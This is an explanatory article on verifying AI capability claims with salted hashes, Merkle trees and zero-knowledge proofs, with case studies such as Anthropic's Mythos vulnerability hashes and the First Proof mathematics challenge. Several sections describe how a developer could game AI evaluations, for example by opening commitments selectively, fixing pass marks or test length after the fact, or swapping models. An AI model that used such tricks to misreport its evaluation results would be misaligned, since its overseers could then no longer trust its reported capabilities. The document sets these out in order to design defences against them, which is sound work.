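# Verifying AI capability claims with commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

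## What is being claimed, and what are commitments and zero-knowledge proofs?

A capability claim is a statement that a given AI system can, or cannot, do a stated task to a stated standard. AI developers make such claims in product announcements, safety reports and dealings with regulators, and outsiders often must rely on the developer's word. Two cryptographic tools can help. A commitment lets a developer fix its evidence now so that it cannot swap it later. A zero-knowledge proof lets the developer convince someone that the evidence exists and supports the claim, without showing the evidence. Zero-knowledge proofs date from 1985 but have been used on large language models for only a few years.

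Suppose a laboratory claims that its unreleased model scores at least 70 out of 100 on a test of dangerous knowledge, such as how to grow and spread a pathogen. The laboratory might say this to explain why it is holding the model back, to warn a government, or to persuade a rival that it is ahead. A regulator wants to check the claim. It could put the test questions to a public model itself, but only the laboratory has access to this one. In cryptography, the laboratory is called the prover, the party that makes the claim, and the regulator is called the verifier, the party that checks it.

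The doubt is reasonable. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) points out that a developer acting in bad faith can invent the outputs or the average score, and that a developer whose best model is expensive to run has a motive to advertise that model and serve another. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls the remedy "verifiable testing", meaning evidence that a reported score comes from the declared test and a committed model, under agreed rules of evaluation.

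### What each side wants to hide

The laboratory's first secret is the model's weights, the billions of numbers produced by training. Anyone who copies them has the model. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) treats the weights as intellectual property and adds that trained models can memorise and leak sensitive training examples. When the test measures dangerous knowledge, a more direct reason to keep the weights secret is that they are themselves dangerous.

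The prompts matter too. A laboratory usually adds instructions, worked examples and sometimes tools to a question to get the best performance from its model. These additions are know-how, and here they may also show people how to get dangerous answers from others' models.

Developers may also have reason to keep a model's outputs secret. A correct answer to a question about pathogens should stay off the internet. South and colleagues add two commercial reasons. A competitor can train a copycat model on published outputs, and an auditor can search them for weaknesses that the test wasn't designed to measure. Their example is a face-recognition system whose single accuracy figure hides much better results on white and male faces. The public has less cause to respect the wish to hide such weaknesses than any other reason for secrecy.

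The laboratory may even want to hide the exact score. Scores of 71 and 94 both make the claim true, but the difference matters to a rival planning its budget or a thief deciding whether to steal the weights.

The tester also has to keep its questions secret until the laboratory has fixed the model. Otherwise the laboratory can train on them, and the score then measures preparation rather than capability. To prevent this, Liang and colleagues' protocol has the trainer commit to the weights before the auditor chooses the test material. A tester who hopes to reuse the questions on next year's model has to keep them secret even after the commitment. The answer key is more sensitive still, because the laboratory could use it to cheat and, on this subject, it would be dangerous for anyone to have. Hiding the model from the tester and the questions from the laboratory at the same time is harder,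 because the model has to be run on the questions somewhere. One candidate is trusted hardware, an area of a processor sealed off from the processor's owner.

### Commitments

A commitment is a short published value that fixes a piece of data without revealing it, and that its maker can open later. It must be hiding, meaning that the published value reveals nothing about the data, and binding, meaning that the maker cannot open it to different data.

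A commitment usually relies on a cryptographic hash function such as SHA-256, which turns a file of any length into a string of 256 bits. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives an unrelated string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string.

Hashing a score is not enough to hide it. Suppose the model scored 74 and the laboratory publishes the hash of "74". A rival can hash every whole number from 0 to 100, only 101 values, and see which hash matches. This works even if the hash function is sound, because there are so few possible inputs. A yes-or-no answer or the letter of a multiple-choice answer can be recovered the same way.

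The cure is a salt, a long random number that the laboratory hashes together with the score:

commitment = SHA-256(salt, 74)

With a salt of 128 random bits, the rival has to try each of the 101 scores with each of about 3.4 × 10³⁸ salts. To open the commitment, the laboratory sends the verifier the salt and the number 74, and the verifier hashes them and compares the result with the commitment. *Selective Disclosure for JSON Web Tokens*, by Fett, Yasuda and Campbell, is an internet standard for digital credentials that lets people show one item and withhold the rest. It recommends salts of at least 128 bits and requires a fresh salt for every item. If a laboratory used one salt for two scores, opening the first would reveal the salt, and the rival could then find the second score in at most 101 guesses.

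Binding depends on a different property of the hash function, collision resistance, which means that nobody can find two inputs with the same hash. Without it, a laboratory could find one salt for a score of 74 and another for a score of 62 that both lead to the same published value, then decide later which score to claim it had committed to. The salt doesn't prevent this, because the laboratory chooses it. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) likewise attributes hiding to the salt and binding to the hash function, in a scheme for valuing training data.

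### Merkle trees

A score is based on hundreds or thousands of transcripts, one for each question. A Merkle tree lets the laboratory commit to all of them with one hash and later open any one without handing over the rest. If the laboratory instead hashed the transcripts as a single bundle, it would have to hand over all of them to open one.

Suppose the laboratory has four transcripts. It hashes each with its own salt to get h1, h2, h3 and h4. It hashes h1 and h2 together into h12, and h3 and h4 into h34. It then hashes h12 and h34 together into a single value, the root, and publishes only that. Later the verifier asks for transcript 3. The laboratory sends the transcript, its salt, and two hashes, h4 and h12. The verifier computes h3 from the transcript and salt, h34 from h3 and h4, and the root from h12 and h34. If the result equals the published root, this is the transcript that the laboratory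 committed to. The salts prevent the verifier from using h4 and h12 to guess the other transcripts.

The number of extra hashes grows with the logarithm of the number of records, so a test of 1,000 questions needs ten, or 320 bytes. *PrivaDE* (2025), a design for data markets, also hashes each record together with its position, so a laboratory could not pass off its good answer to question 3 as its answer to question 7. It gives records and inner nodes different tags so that nobody can present an inner node as a record.

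Merkle trees are old and well tested. *Right to History* (2026), a proposal for logging what AI agents do, cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed 3 kilobytes of proof. Websites identify themselves with certificates, and the public logs of those certificates also use Merkle trees. A draft IETF standard, *Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026), puts the path through the tree into the certificate itself.

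### Statements, witnesses and NP relations

Before one side can prove a claim about hidden data to the other, both need an exact account of what would make it true. The public part of the claim is called the statement, and the secret evidence that makes it true is called the witness. For example, "8,633 is the product of two primes" is a statement, and the pair 89 and 97 is its witness. NIST, the US standards agency, explains the terms with a much larger number of the same kind, where the number is the public half of an RSA key and the witness is its pair of secret prime factors.

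An NP relation is a rule by which a computer can quickly check whether a witness supports a statement. Formally, it is a set of pairs (x, w), where x is a statement and w is a witness. Both the witness's length and the checking time may grow only polynomially with the statement's length. A statement is true if the relation pairs it with at least one witness. A witness can be hard to find even though it is easy to check. For example, ordinary computers can't factor a number of several hundred digits, but they can multiply its factors back together in an instant.

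For the laboratory, the statement x consists of the commitment to the weights, the model's architecture, the test questions, the marking rule and the threshold of 70. The witness w consists of the weights, the salt and the model's outputs. The checking program does the following:

1. It hashes the salt and the weights and compares the result with the commitment.
2. It runs the model on each question and compares the results with the outputs in the witness.
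3. It marks the outputs, adds up the score and accepts if the total is 70 or more.

Liang and colleagues set up their relation in much the same way, but they make the value the model attains public. Here that value stays in the witness, and the last step is a range predicate, a statement that a hidden number lies between two public limits. Some capability claims, such as those that depend on a human grader's opinion, do not reduce to a program like this one as they stand.

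The obvious way to prove a claim using an NP relation is to send the witness, which convinces the verifier but also reveals the whole witness. *Verification in ML* (Goldwasser, Kolli and Anand, 2026), lecture notes from a course at MIT, illustrates this with factoring. The verifier only needs to learn that a number is the product of two primes, but also learns the primes themselves.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

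Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff showed in the 1980s how to avoid this. They changed two things about the ordinary notion of a proof. The verifier may ask questions instead of only reading, and may choose them at random, at the price of a tiny chance of error. A zero-knowledge proof then has to meet three requirements:

- Completeness: if the statement is true and both sides follow the rules, the verifier accepts.
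- Soundness: if the statement is false, the verifier accepts only with negligible probability, whatever the prover tries.
- Zero knowledge: the verifier learns nothing except that the statement is true.

The standard example is map colouring. In Europe, the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany and France share five borders: Netherlands–Belgium, Netherlands–Germany, Belgium–Germany, Belgium–France and Germany–France. The statement to prove is that three colours are enough to colour this map with no two neighbours alike. The prover's witness is a colouring that does this, with the Netherlands and France red, Belgium green and Germany blue. Anyone can find that colouring in a few seconds, but nobody knows a method that is always fast for maps with thousands of countries. The proof works the same way for those larger maps. One round of it goes like this.

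1. The prover shuffles the three colours at random. Say red becomes blue, green becomes red and blue becomes green. Now the Netherlands and France are blue, Belgium is red and Germany is green.
2. The prover commits to the colour of each country with a salted hash and sends the four hashes.
3. The verifier picks one of the five borders at random, say Belgium–France.
4. The prover opens those two commitments by sending "red" and "blue" with their salts.
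5. The verifier recomputes the two hashes, and checks that the colours are different and belong to the agreed three.

They then repeat the whole thing with a new shuffle and new salts.

An honest prover passes every round, so the protocol is complete. To illustrate soundness, we can replace the Netherlands with Luxembourg. Each of the four countries now borders the other three, so three colours no longer suffice. Whatever the prover commits to, at least one of the six borders will have a fault. Binding stops the prover from changing a colour after hearing the question, so the verifier catches a cheating prover with a probability of at least 1/6 in each round. The chance of a cheating prover passing 20 rounds is at most (5/6)²⁰, or about 2.6 per cent. For 100 rounds, the limit is about one in 83 million.

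When the statement is true, the verifier sees only two different colours on one border in each round. Because of the shuffle, all six ordered pairs of different colours are equally likely, whatever the real colouring is, and "blue" in one round has no connection with "blue" in the next. Without the shuffle, the verifier could learn the whole colouring in two rounds by checking the Netherlands–Belgium and Germany–France borders, which together include every country on the map.

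Cryptographers define "learns nothing" precisely with a simulator, a program that produces convincing transcripts of the conversation without the witness or the prover's help. For the map, the simulator guesses which border the verifier will ask about. It commits to random, different colours for the two countries on that border and arbitrary colours for the others, then shows the four hashes to the verifier's program. If the verifier asks about the guessed border, the simulator opens those two commitments and keeps the transcript. If not, it rewinds the verifier to the start of the round and tries again, needing about five attempts on average. Because the unopened commitments hide their contents, no efficient test can distinguish the transcript from that of a real conversation. The verifier could therefore have worked out alone anything it could work out from talking to the prover. A dishonest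 prover cannot use this trick because it cannot rewind a live verifier after a failed round.

Map colouring is NP-complete, which means that a computer can quickly translate any statement with an NP relation into a colouring problem that has a solution exactly when the statement is true. The translation produces a network of points and links that may not fit on a flat map, but the protocol is the same. Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson used this in 1986 to show that every such statement has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse) exist. The claim "this committed model scores at least 70 on these questions" could in principle become a vast colouring problem, but designers instead write the computation as an arithmetic circuit, a long series of additions and multiplications, because this suits a neural network far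 better.

The first of two refinements that matter for claims about AI is proving that the prover has something, not only that it exists. Balan, Learney and Wood (2025), in *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, observe that SHA-256 must give the same output for at least two different 257-bit inputs, because there are more inputs than outputs, but this doesn't mean anyone knows such a pair. Similarly, weights that score 70 on a given test very probably exist, but the claim of interest is that the laboratory has them. A proof of knowledge establishes this, and its definition again relies on rewinding. If someone could rewind a successful prover and ask further questions about the same commitments, the answers would yield the witness. In the map example, asking about every border in turn would reveal the colouring.

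A failed proof also does not show that the claim is false. Goldwasser and colleagues stress that a verifier who rejects has merely not been convinced. A laboratory that fails to prove a score of 70, or declines to try, has not shown that its model scores less.

### Non-interactive and succinct proofs

The map protocol convinces only the person who chose the borders. A bystander who reads the transcript can't rule out that the two sides agreed on the questions beforehand, or that a simulator generated it. A laboratory that wanted to convince a regulator, several customers and the public would have to go through the rounds with each of them.

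A non-interactive proof is a single message that anyone can check. It is usually made with the Fiat–Shamir heuristic, which replaces the verifier's random choices with a hash. The prover prepares the commitments for all the rounds at once, hashes them, and uses the result to determine which border to open in each round. Readers can recompute the hash to check that the prover did not pick the borders itself. However, a cheating prover can now retry in private, with fresh salts each time, until the hash selects borders that don't expose the cheating. Odds of one in 83 million are too weak, because a computer can make that many attempts in an afternoon. On the Luxembourg map, lowering the chance per attempt to one in 2¹²⁸ takes about 490 rounds instead of 100.

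A proof is succinct if its size and the time to check it grow more slowly than the computation it is about. Without this, checking a proof about a large model could take the regulator as much computation as running the model. A proof with both properties is a zk-SNARK, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge". ("Argument" means that soundness holds against provers with limited computing power, as all real provers have.) In *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), for example, a provider publishes a hash of its model's parameters and returns each answer with a proof whose size does not depend on the size of the model. The prover does most of the work. When Liang and colleagues timed the main operations of a model with 13 billion parameters on a text of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), making the proof took 131 seconds and checking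 it took less than half a second.

Some zk-SNARKs also need a trusted setup, in which someone generates public data from secret random numbers before the first proof. Anyone who keeps those numbers can forge proofs, so a regulator should not let the laboratory run the setup alone. Other systems, called transparent, need no trusted setup. No general standard yet exists for making such choices. NIST has called for proposals that include zero-knowledge proofs of knowledge, and received the first previews in 2026.

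### Three ways to back a claim

The laboratory with the unreleased model can give the regulator the weights, or access to them, along with the prompts and outputs, so that the regulator can rerun the test. This requires no cryptography and works for any claim that a competent person can judge, including claims that no program can score. But someone outside the laboratory then sees the secrets, and the laboratory has to trust that person's discretion and computer security.

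The laboratory can commit to its evidence now and reveal it later. It publishes the root of a Merkle tree over the weights, the transcripts and the score, then in a year, say, when the model is public or the danger has passed, it reveals all of the data or a few records that the regulator picks. This suits claims about timing, such as having had a capability before a certain date. Until the data is revealed, though, the regulator knows only that the laboratory has committed to some data.

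The laboratory can instead prove its claim without revealing the weights, the outputs or the exact score. It commits to the weights, receives the questions, runs the model and sends the regulator a zk-SNARK proving that the committed model scored at least 70. The regulator is convinced the same day. This method takes a lot of computing and requires a claim exact enough for a program to check.

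## What does a commitment prove by itself?

If the laboratory publishes a hash today and the matching file next year, readers can conclude that this exact file existed by the day the hash appeared. Until the file is released, they can't tell whether the laboratory has a file behind the hash at all. A hash looks like random bits, so the laboratory could have published random bits or copied somebody else's hash, and nobody could tell until it failed to produce a matching file.

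A hash contains no date, so readers have to infer one from where it was published. If it appeared only on the laboratory's own website, which the laboratory can edit, readers have to rely on copies that other people kept. A newspaper, a mailing list or a public log is better. Publication shows only that the file existed by that date, and the file may be much older. To show that a test took place after a certain day, the laboratory has to include something in the test that nobody could have known before then. For example, the regulator can send a random number once the laboratory has committed to the weights, and that number can determine which questions the model gets.

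A file can match its hash and still be false or incomplete. For example, a file of 1,000 excellent answers about pathogens would match its hash even if a biologist or a different model had written the answers, or if the laboratory had run the test five times and kept the best ones.

### What to fix before a test

Commitments are still useful, because many arguments about a score concern things that somebody could have changed after seeing it.

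The laboratory should commit to the weights before the tester draws the questions, so that it can't test one model and later attach the score to another. The commitment has to cover the weights themselves rather than a version name, because the laboratory decides which files the name refers to.

The tester can commit to its questions, so that it can't drop the ones the model got right or swap in harder ones, and the laboratory can't accuse it of having done so. The grading rule is harder to write down, because it has to cover cases such as an answer with the right method and the wrong units. The committed file should include the marking program, the number of attempts at each question and any help the model gets from prompts and tools. If another language model does the marking, the file should also include that model's exact version and instructions. Otherwise the two sides will argue about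 borderline answers when they already know how each one affects the score.

If a laboratory commits to a pass mark in advance, it cannot score 66 and then claim that the pass mark had always been 65. The committed file should also state the number of questions. A model that gets 60 per cent of such questions right in the long run has a 38 per cent chance of scoring at least 70 per cent on ten questions, but only about a 2.5 per cent chance on 100. A laboratory that can choose the test's length afterwards will therefore pass far more often than it should.

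PRML, an open format that a single developer proposed in 2026, puts most of these choices into one file and hashes it before the run. The tool in *PRML pre-registration integration for Inspect AI eval logs* records the metric, the pass mark, a hash of the test set, the model version, the sample size and the random seed. Its example requires a refusal rate of at least 0.95 on 500 samples. After the run, the tool reports that the model passed, that it failed or that somebody changed the file. The example identifies the model by name, not by a hash of its weights, so it would not settle a dispute about which model ran.

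Hardly any AI evaluations are preregistered yet. *PRML tamper evident pre commitment for AI evaluation claims* cites a count by Evaluation Cards, a scheme for documenting AI tests, in which the preregistration field was filled in for 0.0 per cent of 635 benchmarks. PRML is also untested as security software. Its developer wrote all four implementations and, in *Independent cryptographic review of PRML*, asks for an outsider to try to break them, since they may all contain the same mistakes.

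The run log, meaning the record of every prompt, output, error and restart, doesn't exist before the test, so the laboratory has to commit to it as it goes along. One method is a hash chain, in which each new hash covers the latest record and the previous hash:

hash 212 = SHA-256(record 212, hash 211)

Publishing the last hash every evening commits the laboratory to that day's whole log. If it later deletes or rewrites record 212, every hash from that point on changes, and the last one no longer matches the published hash. This settles disputes about edited or missing runs. But the length of a record can reveal something about its contents. *Constant-Size Cryptographic Evidence Structures for Regulated AI Workflows* (2025) gives an example from medicine, where a large record may indicate a scan or a long clinical note. A long transcript might indicate a question that was difficult for the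 model. Padding all records to the same size hides these differences.

### The Mythos hashes

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with a striking ability to find flaws in software and write exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break in. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. They argue that if a model finds a flaw nobody knew about, it can't have remembered it from its training data. Over 99 per cent of the vulnerabilities had no patch yet, and publishing them would have helped attackers, so the team described a few patched ones in full and published 15 hashes for others.

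Each commitment is the SHA-3-224 hash of a document, either a report or a demonstration exploit. Six concern ways for an ordinary user to take full control of a computer, three concern cryptography libraries and two concern browsers. The other four concern a virtual machine monitor (software that keeps cloud customers apart), a phone's lock screen, a way to crash an operating system remotely and a logic error in the Linux kernel. Carlini and colleagues promised to replace each hash with a link to the document within 135 days of reporting the flaw to those responsible for the software. They concede in a footnote that the hashes prove nothing about what is in the files, which "could be empty".

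The paper attributes the scheme's security to preimage resistance, the difficulty of working back from a hash to the file, but binding depends on collision resistance. In practice this makes no difference, since finding two files with the same SHA-3-224 hash would take about 2¹¹² attempts. The paper also doesn't mention a salt. Omitting one would be a mistake for a score, which is easy to guess, but is safe for a long report that nobody could guess word for word.

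As far as the post shows, Anthropic had opened none of the 15 commitments by 17 July 2026, 101 days after publication, when the post still listed every hash. This broke no promise, because the deadline was 20 August for a flaw that Anthropic reported on the day of the post, and later for one reported later. Some of the flaws seem to have become public. One hash is for a flaw in a virtual machine monitor written in a memory-safe language, and in November Anthropic listed a flaw that fits this description in Firecracker, a monitor written in Rust. But readers could have matched the descriptions without any hash, and only the original document can open the commitment.

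Anthropic started a much larger ledger on 22 May, this time with SHA-3-512 hashes. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), posted to a public security mailing list the next day, is a record of the launch from outside the company. According to Anthropic (2026), the ledger had 7,349 entries by 2 November. The company had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629.

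Anthropic's November figures don't include a total for opened hashes. The best counts come from the security company VulnCheck. *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* (Garrity, 2026) reported 27 fixed and published vulnerabilities on 9 June. Three months later, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reported 202, in 113 projects, among 2,736 entries. Anthropic names a project only when it opens the entry, so it had opened at least 7 per cent of the entries.

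Outsiders can easily check whether an opened hash matches, because Anthropic normally publishes the original file with it and explains how to hash the file in *About this dashboard* (2026). No outsider seems to have published the results of such a check, and Garrity's reviews compare totals and dates, not hashes.

A match between a file and its hash may add little. Anthropic's *ANT-2026-2FETJP49 · randombit/botan* (2026) opens the ledger entry for a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library that could be made to accept a forged certificate for any website. It gives the commitment date as 28 March, but the file contains a creation time of 14 May. This exact file can therefore hardly have existed in March, and it can't be one that Anthropic hashed for its April post. Anthropic now explains that the commitment dates come from its own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or listed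 a hash. Outsiders could not have seen this hash in the ledger before 22 May, more than six weeks after Botan was patched. The patch is much better evidence than the hash of when Anthropic knew about the flaw.

The Botan file also contains an email that mentions an attached demonstration, but the field for the demonstration's hash is empty, so the commitment doesn't cover the demonstration. The email also says that a language model found the flaw. That may well be true, but the hash shows only that the sentence was in the file.

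Anthropic has come to claim less for its ledger. In May, Anthropic's *Disclosure ledger* called the hashes "proof of possession" and said they were posted as soon as an outside firm had validated a finding. Anthropic (2026) also said the hashes made it possible to prove the commitment date. By November, Anthropic claimed only, and correctly, that readers could check later details against the hashes.

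The main complaint is that nobody can check a sealed finding. In June, Garrity pointed out that ten findings were past the 90-day limit in Anthropic's disclosure policy and still sealed, and that 168 more would reach it within 30 days. He also found the policy unclear. In one passage, Anthropic aims to publish after 90 days or a patch, whichever comes first, but in another it generally waits 45 days after a patch, and there are extensions and exceptions. In September, Garrity complained that Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patched findings against the 202 in the ledger. Some of that gap may be patched flaws still in the 45-day wait. A sealed finding could also be a false alarm or an ordinary bug instead of a vulnerability. Garrity recalled the five findings Mythos reported in the file-transfer program curl. According to curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, three were false alarms, one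 was an ordinary bug and one was a vulnerability.

Anthropic replies that a flaw must be patched before it is disclosed. There is good reason to wait even longer, because many computers stay unpatched for some time after a patch is released. Carlini and colleagues gave flaws that were already public and patched to Mythos, which wrote working exploits for them without further help. One of the more difficult exploits took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

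This is a good argument against publishing, but Anthropic can and does show vulnerabilities to a few people without publishing them. By November, six outside security firms that it had engaged had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 94.2 per cent as real, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers are unlikely to fix. Those reviews, and the patches, are the evidence that the model can find vulnerabilities. The hashes only stop Anthropic from quietly rewriting a report later, which has some value. Among findings with ratings from both Claude and the software's maintainers available in September, Garrity found that Claude had rated 91.5 per cent as high or critical, while the maintainers had given those ratings to only 51.3 per cent. Claude's rating is part of the hashed file, so if Anthropic lowered it afterwards to look better calibrated, the file would no longer match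 its hash.

### First Proof

In the First Proof challenge of February 2026, the people who set the test made the commitment. Eleven mathematicians, including a Fields medallist, contributed ten questions from their own research that they had answered but not published. Scientific American reported that they uploaded their proofs encrypted, to be decrypted just before midnight on 13 February. AI developers and anyone else interested had about a week to try the questions.

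The mathematicians had grown suspicious of AI companies' announcements. Daniel Spielman of Yale, one of the eleven, said that almost all the papers about people using language models came from the companies that make them and read a bit like advertising. A recent proof from one company, Axiom Math, had turned out to be a misrepresented literature search result. Unpublished questions make it much harder to pass off a search result as a new proof. The encrypted proofs address a different suspicion, that the mathematicians had no solutions of their own or changed them after seeing the AI systems' answers.

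Publishing an encrypted file, unlike publishing only a hash, gives everyone the data and withholds only the key, so the authors can't lose the file or claim to have lost it. But encryption is designed to hide a message, and it doesn't always bind the author to that message. The one-time pad, the simplest perfect cipher, combines the message with a random key of the same length, so the author can later compute a different "key" that turns the encrypted text into any message of that length. Publishing a salted hash of the proof with the encrypted file prevents this substitution.

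The sealed proofs could not show who had solved which problems or how much help an AI system had from people. *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* (Howlett, 2026) covered the outcome the day after the answers were due to open. OpenAI had run an internal model on all ten problems, and its *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness is hard to establish without expert review. A correct proof can use a completely different approach from the sealed one, so a mathematician still has to read it. Nature reported that anonymous specialists judged the answers of four AI systems in a second round, and the best system got 6 out of 10.

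### Selective opening and refusal to open

A commitment limits what its maker can reveal later but doesn't oblige the maker to reveal anything. This makes it possible to fake a successful prediction. Suppose a laboratory wants to show that its model can predict ten yes-or-no events. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. The laboratory publishes a salted hash of each set in a different obscure place, waits for the events, and opens only the commitment to the correct set. The hash and its date are genuine even though the model didn't predict anything.

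Selective opening also works for tests. If a model has a 5 per cent chance of passing any one run, a laboratory that makes 50 runs and commits to each separately has a 92 per cent chance of getting at least one pass to show. It can also lock three PRML files with pass marks of 60, 65 and 70, and later reveal only the one with the highest pass mark the model met. That file would pass the tampering check because nobody changed it.

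A laboratory that publishes a single commitment can refuse to open it. How much this should count against the laboratory depends on how much harm opening it would do. If publishing the file would be harmless, readers can fairly assume that it holds bad news for the laboratory. But an honest laboratory would also keep the file sealed if it described unpatched vulnerabilities, so readers can infer very little from a refusal in that case. This is much of the reason the Mythos hashes are so hard for outsiders to judge.

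The remedy for selective opening is a complete numbered log. The laboratory numbers every attempt before it starts and accounts for every number at the end, so readers can see if it opened only one run out of 50. Anthropic's ledger provides some of this accounting, because Anthropic promises never to remove a hash and withdrawn entries stay on the list. In September Garrity counted 245 withdrawn entries, more than the 202 fixed vulnerabilities. But an entry withdrawn before opening shows only its hash and date. Outsiders can't tell whether the finding was wrong, duplicated a known flaw, or got a new hash because somebody edited the details.

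A log is also no use if the laboratory can practise on another machine and record only the run it likes. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes taps on the network cables that collect the evidence by default, with small and simple devices to hash it. Evaluating the evidence is a separate job. This setup might suit an agreement between governments, but it requires a lot of equipment to check a product announcement.

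A fixed opening date at least lets outsiders see when someone refuses to open a commitment. If First Proof's answers had not appeared by midnight on 13 February, everyone would have known. Anthropic's 135-day limit for opening the April hashes starts when it reports a flaw. Outsiders usually can't see when that happens, so they can't tell whether an unopened hash is overdue.

To remove the choice, the laboratory can encrypt the evidence, publish the encrypted file and give the key to a third party that will release it on the agreed date. The third party should first decrypt the file and compare it with the published hash, since otherwise the laboratory could deposit a worthless file. Splitting the key among five holders, any three of whom can rebuild it, protects against one losing or leaking a share. This would work well for forecasts and test scores. It is much riskier for vulnerabilities,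 because whoever held the keys to thousands of unpatched flaws would be an attractive target for thieves, and the key might be released before the flaws were patched.

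## Which capability claims can be proved in zero knowledge?

*Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson, 1991) uses the map-colouring protocol to show that, if one-way functions exist, anyone who holds evidence for a claim can prove it in zero knowledge, provided a computer can check the evidence quickly. For a map with m borders, the prover and verifier repeat the round m² times, which leaves a cheating prover at most an e⁻ᵐ chance of escaping detection. With 100 borders, that means 10,000 rounds and a chance of at most about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The prover needs only the evidence and an ordinary computer, so a laboratory that holds the weights, prompts and outputs behind a score can prove the score this way.

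Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover claims beyond NP. In *Everything provable is provable in zero-knowledge* (1988), Ben-Or, Goldreich and colleagues showed under the same assumption that every claim with an interactive proof also has a zero-knowledge one. An interactive proof is a conversation in which the verifier may ask random questions, and it can establish claims with no known short witness. Suppose the prover claims that no relabelling of the points in one network of points and links turns it into another. The verifier secretly picks one of the two networks by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels and asks which one it was. If the networks differ, a powerful enough prover can always tell. If they differ only in their labels, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

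*zkPi* (Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh, 2024) notes that zero-knowledge proofs exist in theory for everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. That includes testing a model on every prompt up to a given length, because the computer can try the prompts one after another and reuse the memory. But the prover may need an impractical amount of computing power. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of 20 tokens, and nobody knows a general way for the prover to avoid work on that scale. In practice, laboratories are therefore limited to claims in NP.

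### Claims of presence and claims of absence

Whether a claim falls within that limit depends on its logical form more than on its subject.

| Claim | Logical form | Short evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The committed model scores at least 70 on this test with these settings | One fixed computation | The weights and outputs |
| The committed model scores below 70 on this test with these settings | One fixed computation | The weights and outputs |
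| Some prompt makes the model reach 70 on this test | At least one prompt works | The weights, the prompt and the outputs |
| The laboratory has a proof of this theorem | At least one proof exists, and the laboratory knows it | The proof |
| No prompt makes the model do X | Every prompt fails | None in general |
| No small change to this image changes the network's answer | Every image in a small region gets the same answer | Often, a set of bounds |
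| The model can solve most problems of this kind | An average over many problems | Nothing conclusive, but correct answers to fresh random problems are strong statistical evidence |
| An AI found this proof without human help | A statement about the past | Only records of how the work was done |

A low score with fixed settings is as easy to prove as a high one, because the checking program runs the same steps and only the final comparison changes. Proving that a model will fail on every possible prompt is harder. One successful prompt shows that a model can do something, but 10,000 failures don't rule out success on the next attempt. A laboratory can therefore prove to a government that its model has a dangerous capability more easily than it can prove that the model lacks one.

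Better methods will probably not remove this asymmetry. Most researchers believe that NP differs from coNP, the class of claims that have a short disproof whenever they are false. As Ilango explains in *Gödel in Cryptography* (2025), this would mean, roughly, that in any proof system, some logical formulas are false whatever values their variables take but have no short proof of this. Neural networks can encode such formulas, so if the conjecture is true, some networks that never do X have no short proof that they never do it.

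The laboratory can instead prove a narrower claim, such as that none of 10,000 listed prompts makes the model do X, because checking the list is one fixed computation. How reassuring the proof is depends on how hard the people who wrote the list tried to find prompts that would make the model do X.

### Universal claims with short certificates

Many universal claims have short proofs. The rule that n + m = m + n covers infinitely many pairs of numbers, but its proof takes only a few lines. A prover needs a short argument that covers all the cases at once.

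A prover can sometimes show in zero knowledge that no values satisfy a logical formula. Suppose a formula requires "A or B", "A or not B", "not A or B" and "not A or not B" to all hold. The first two force A to be true and the last two force A to be false, so no values of A and B satisfy the formula. This kind of argument, called a resolution proof, avoids trying every combination of values. With hundreds of variables, there can be more combinations than any computer could try. ZKUNSAT was the first practical system for showing in zero knowledge that a hidden resolution proof is valid. It needs a separate commitment for every intermediate conclusion, so the prover's memory use grows with the fully written-out proof. *Scaling Zero Knowledge UNSAT Verification via Normalized Chaining* (2026) builds on ZKUNSAT and aims to reduce that overhead. Neither system helps with a formula whose shortest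 resolution proof is too long to write down.

Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues (2026), in *Certified but Private*, do something similar for neural networks with secret weights. Their system, PANDA, proves local robustness, which means that every image close enough to a given one gets the same label. There are far too many such images to test, so PANDA uses bounds. For example, if a neuron computes 2x − y, where x lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and y between 0.1 and 0.3, its value must lie between 0.5 and 1.1 for every permitted image. The prover can work out bounds for the next layer from these, and so on up to the output. If the bounds show that the score for "3" always exceeds the score for "8", no permitted change to an image of a 3 can make the network label it an 8.

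Simple ranges soon become too wide to be useful. PANDA therefore uses an existing method, CROWN, which encloses each neuron's response between two straight lines to track how different neurons rise and fall with the same pixels. Finding good lines is slow, but the prover can do it outside the proof and prove only that the lines are valid. For the S-shaped response curves in some networks, the verifier needs comparisons at no more than four points, because the gap between line and curve can be smallest only at the two ends of the neuron's range or the two places where the curve is as steep as the line.

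For a network of 2.9 million parameters that reads handwritten digits, making a proof took 226 seconds on one processor core, and checking it took under ten seconds. An earlier system could handle only about 100 parameters. It proved fairness, a similar universal claim, for example that changing only an applicant's sex never changes the decision. The timings for the larger network are slightly too low for a full zero-knowledge proof, because Zhong and colleagues used versions of some components that are not zero-knowledge. They estimate that the zero-knowledge versions would multiply the prover's time by a small constant factor.

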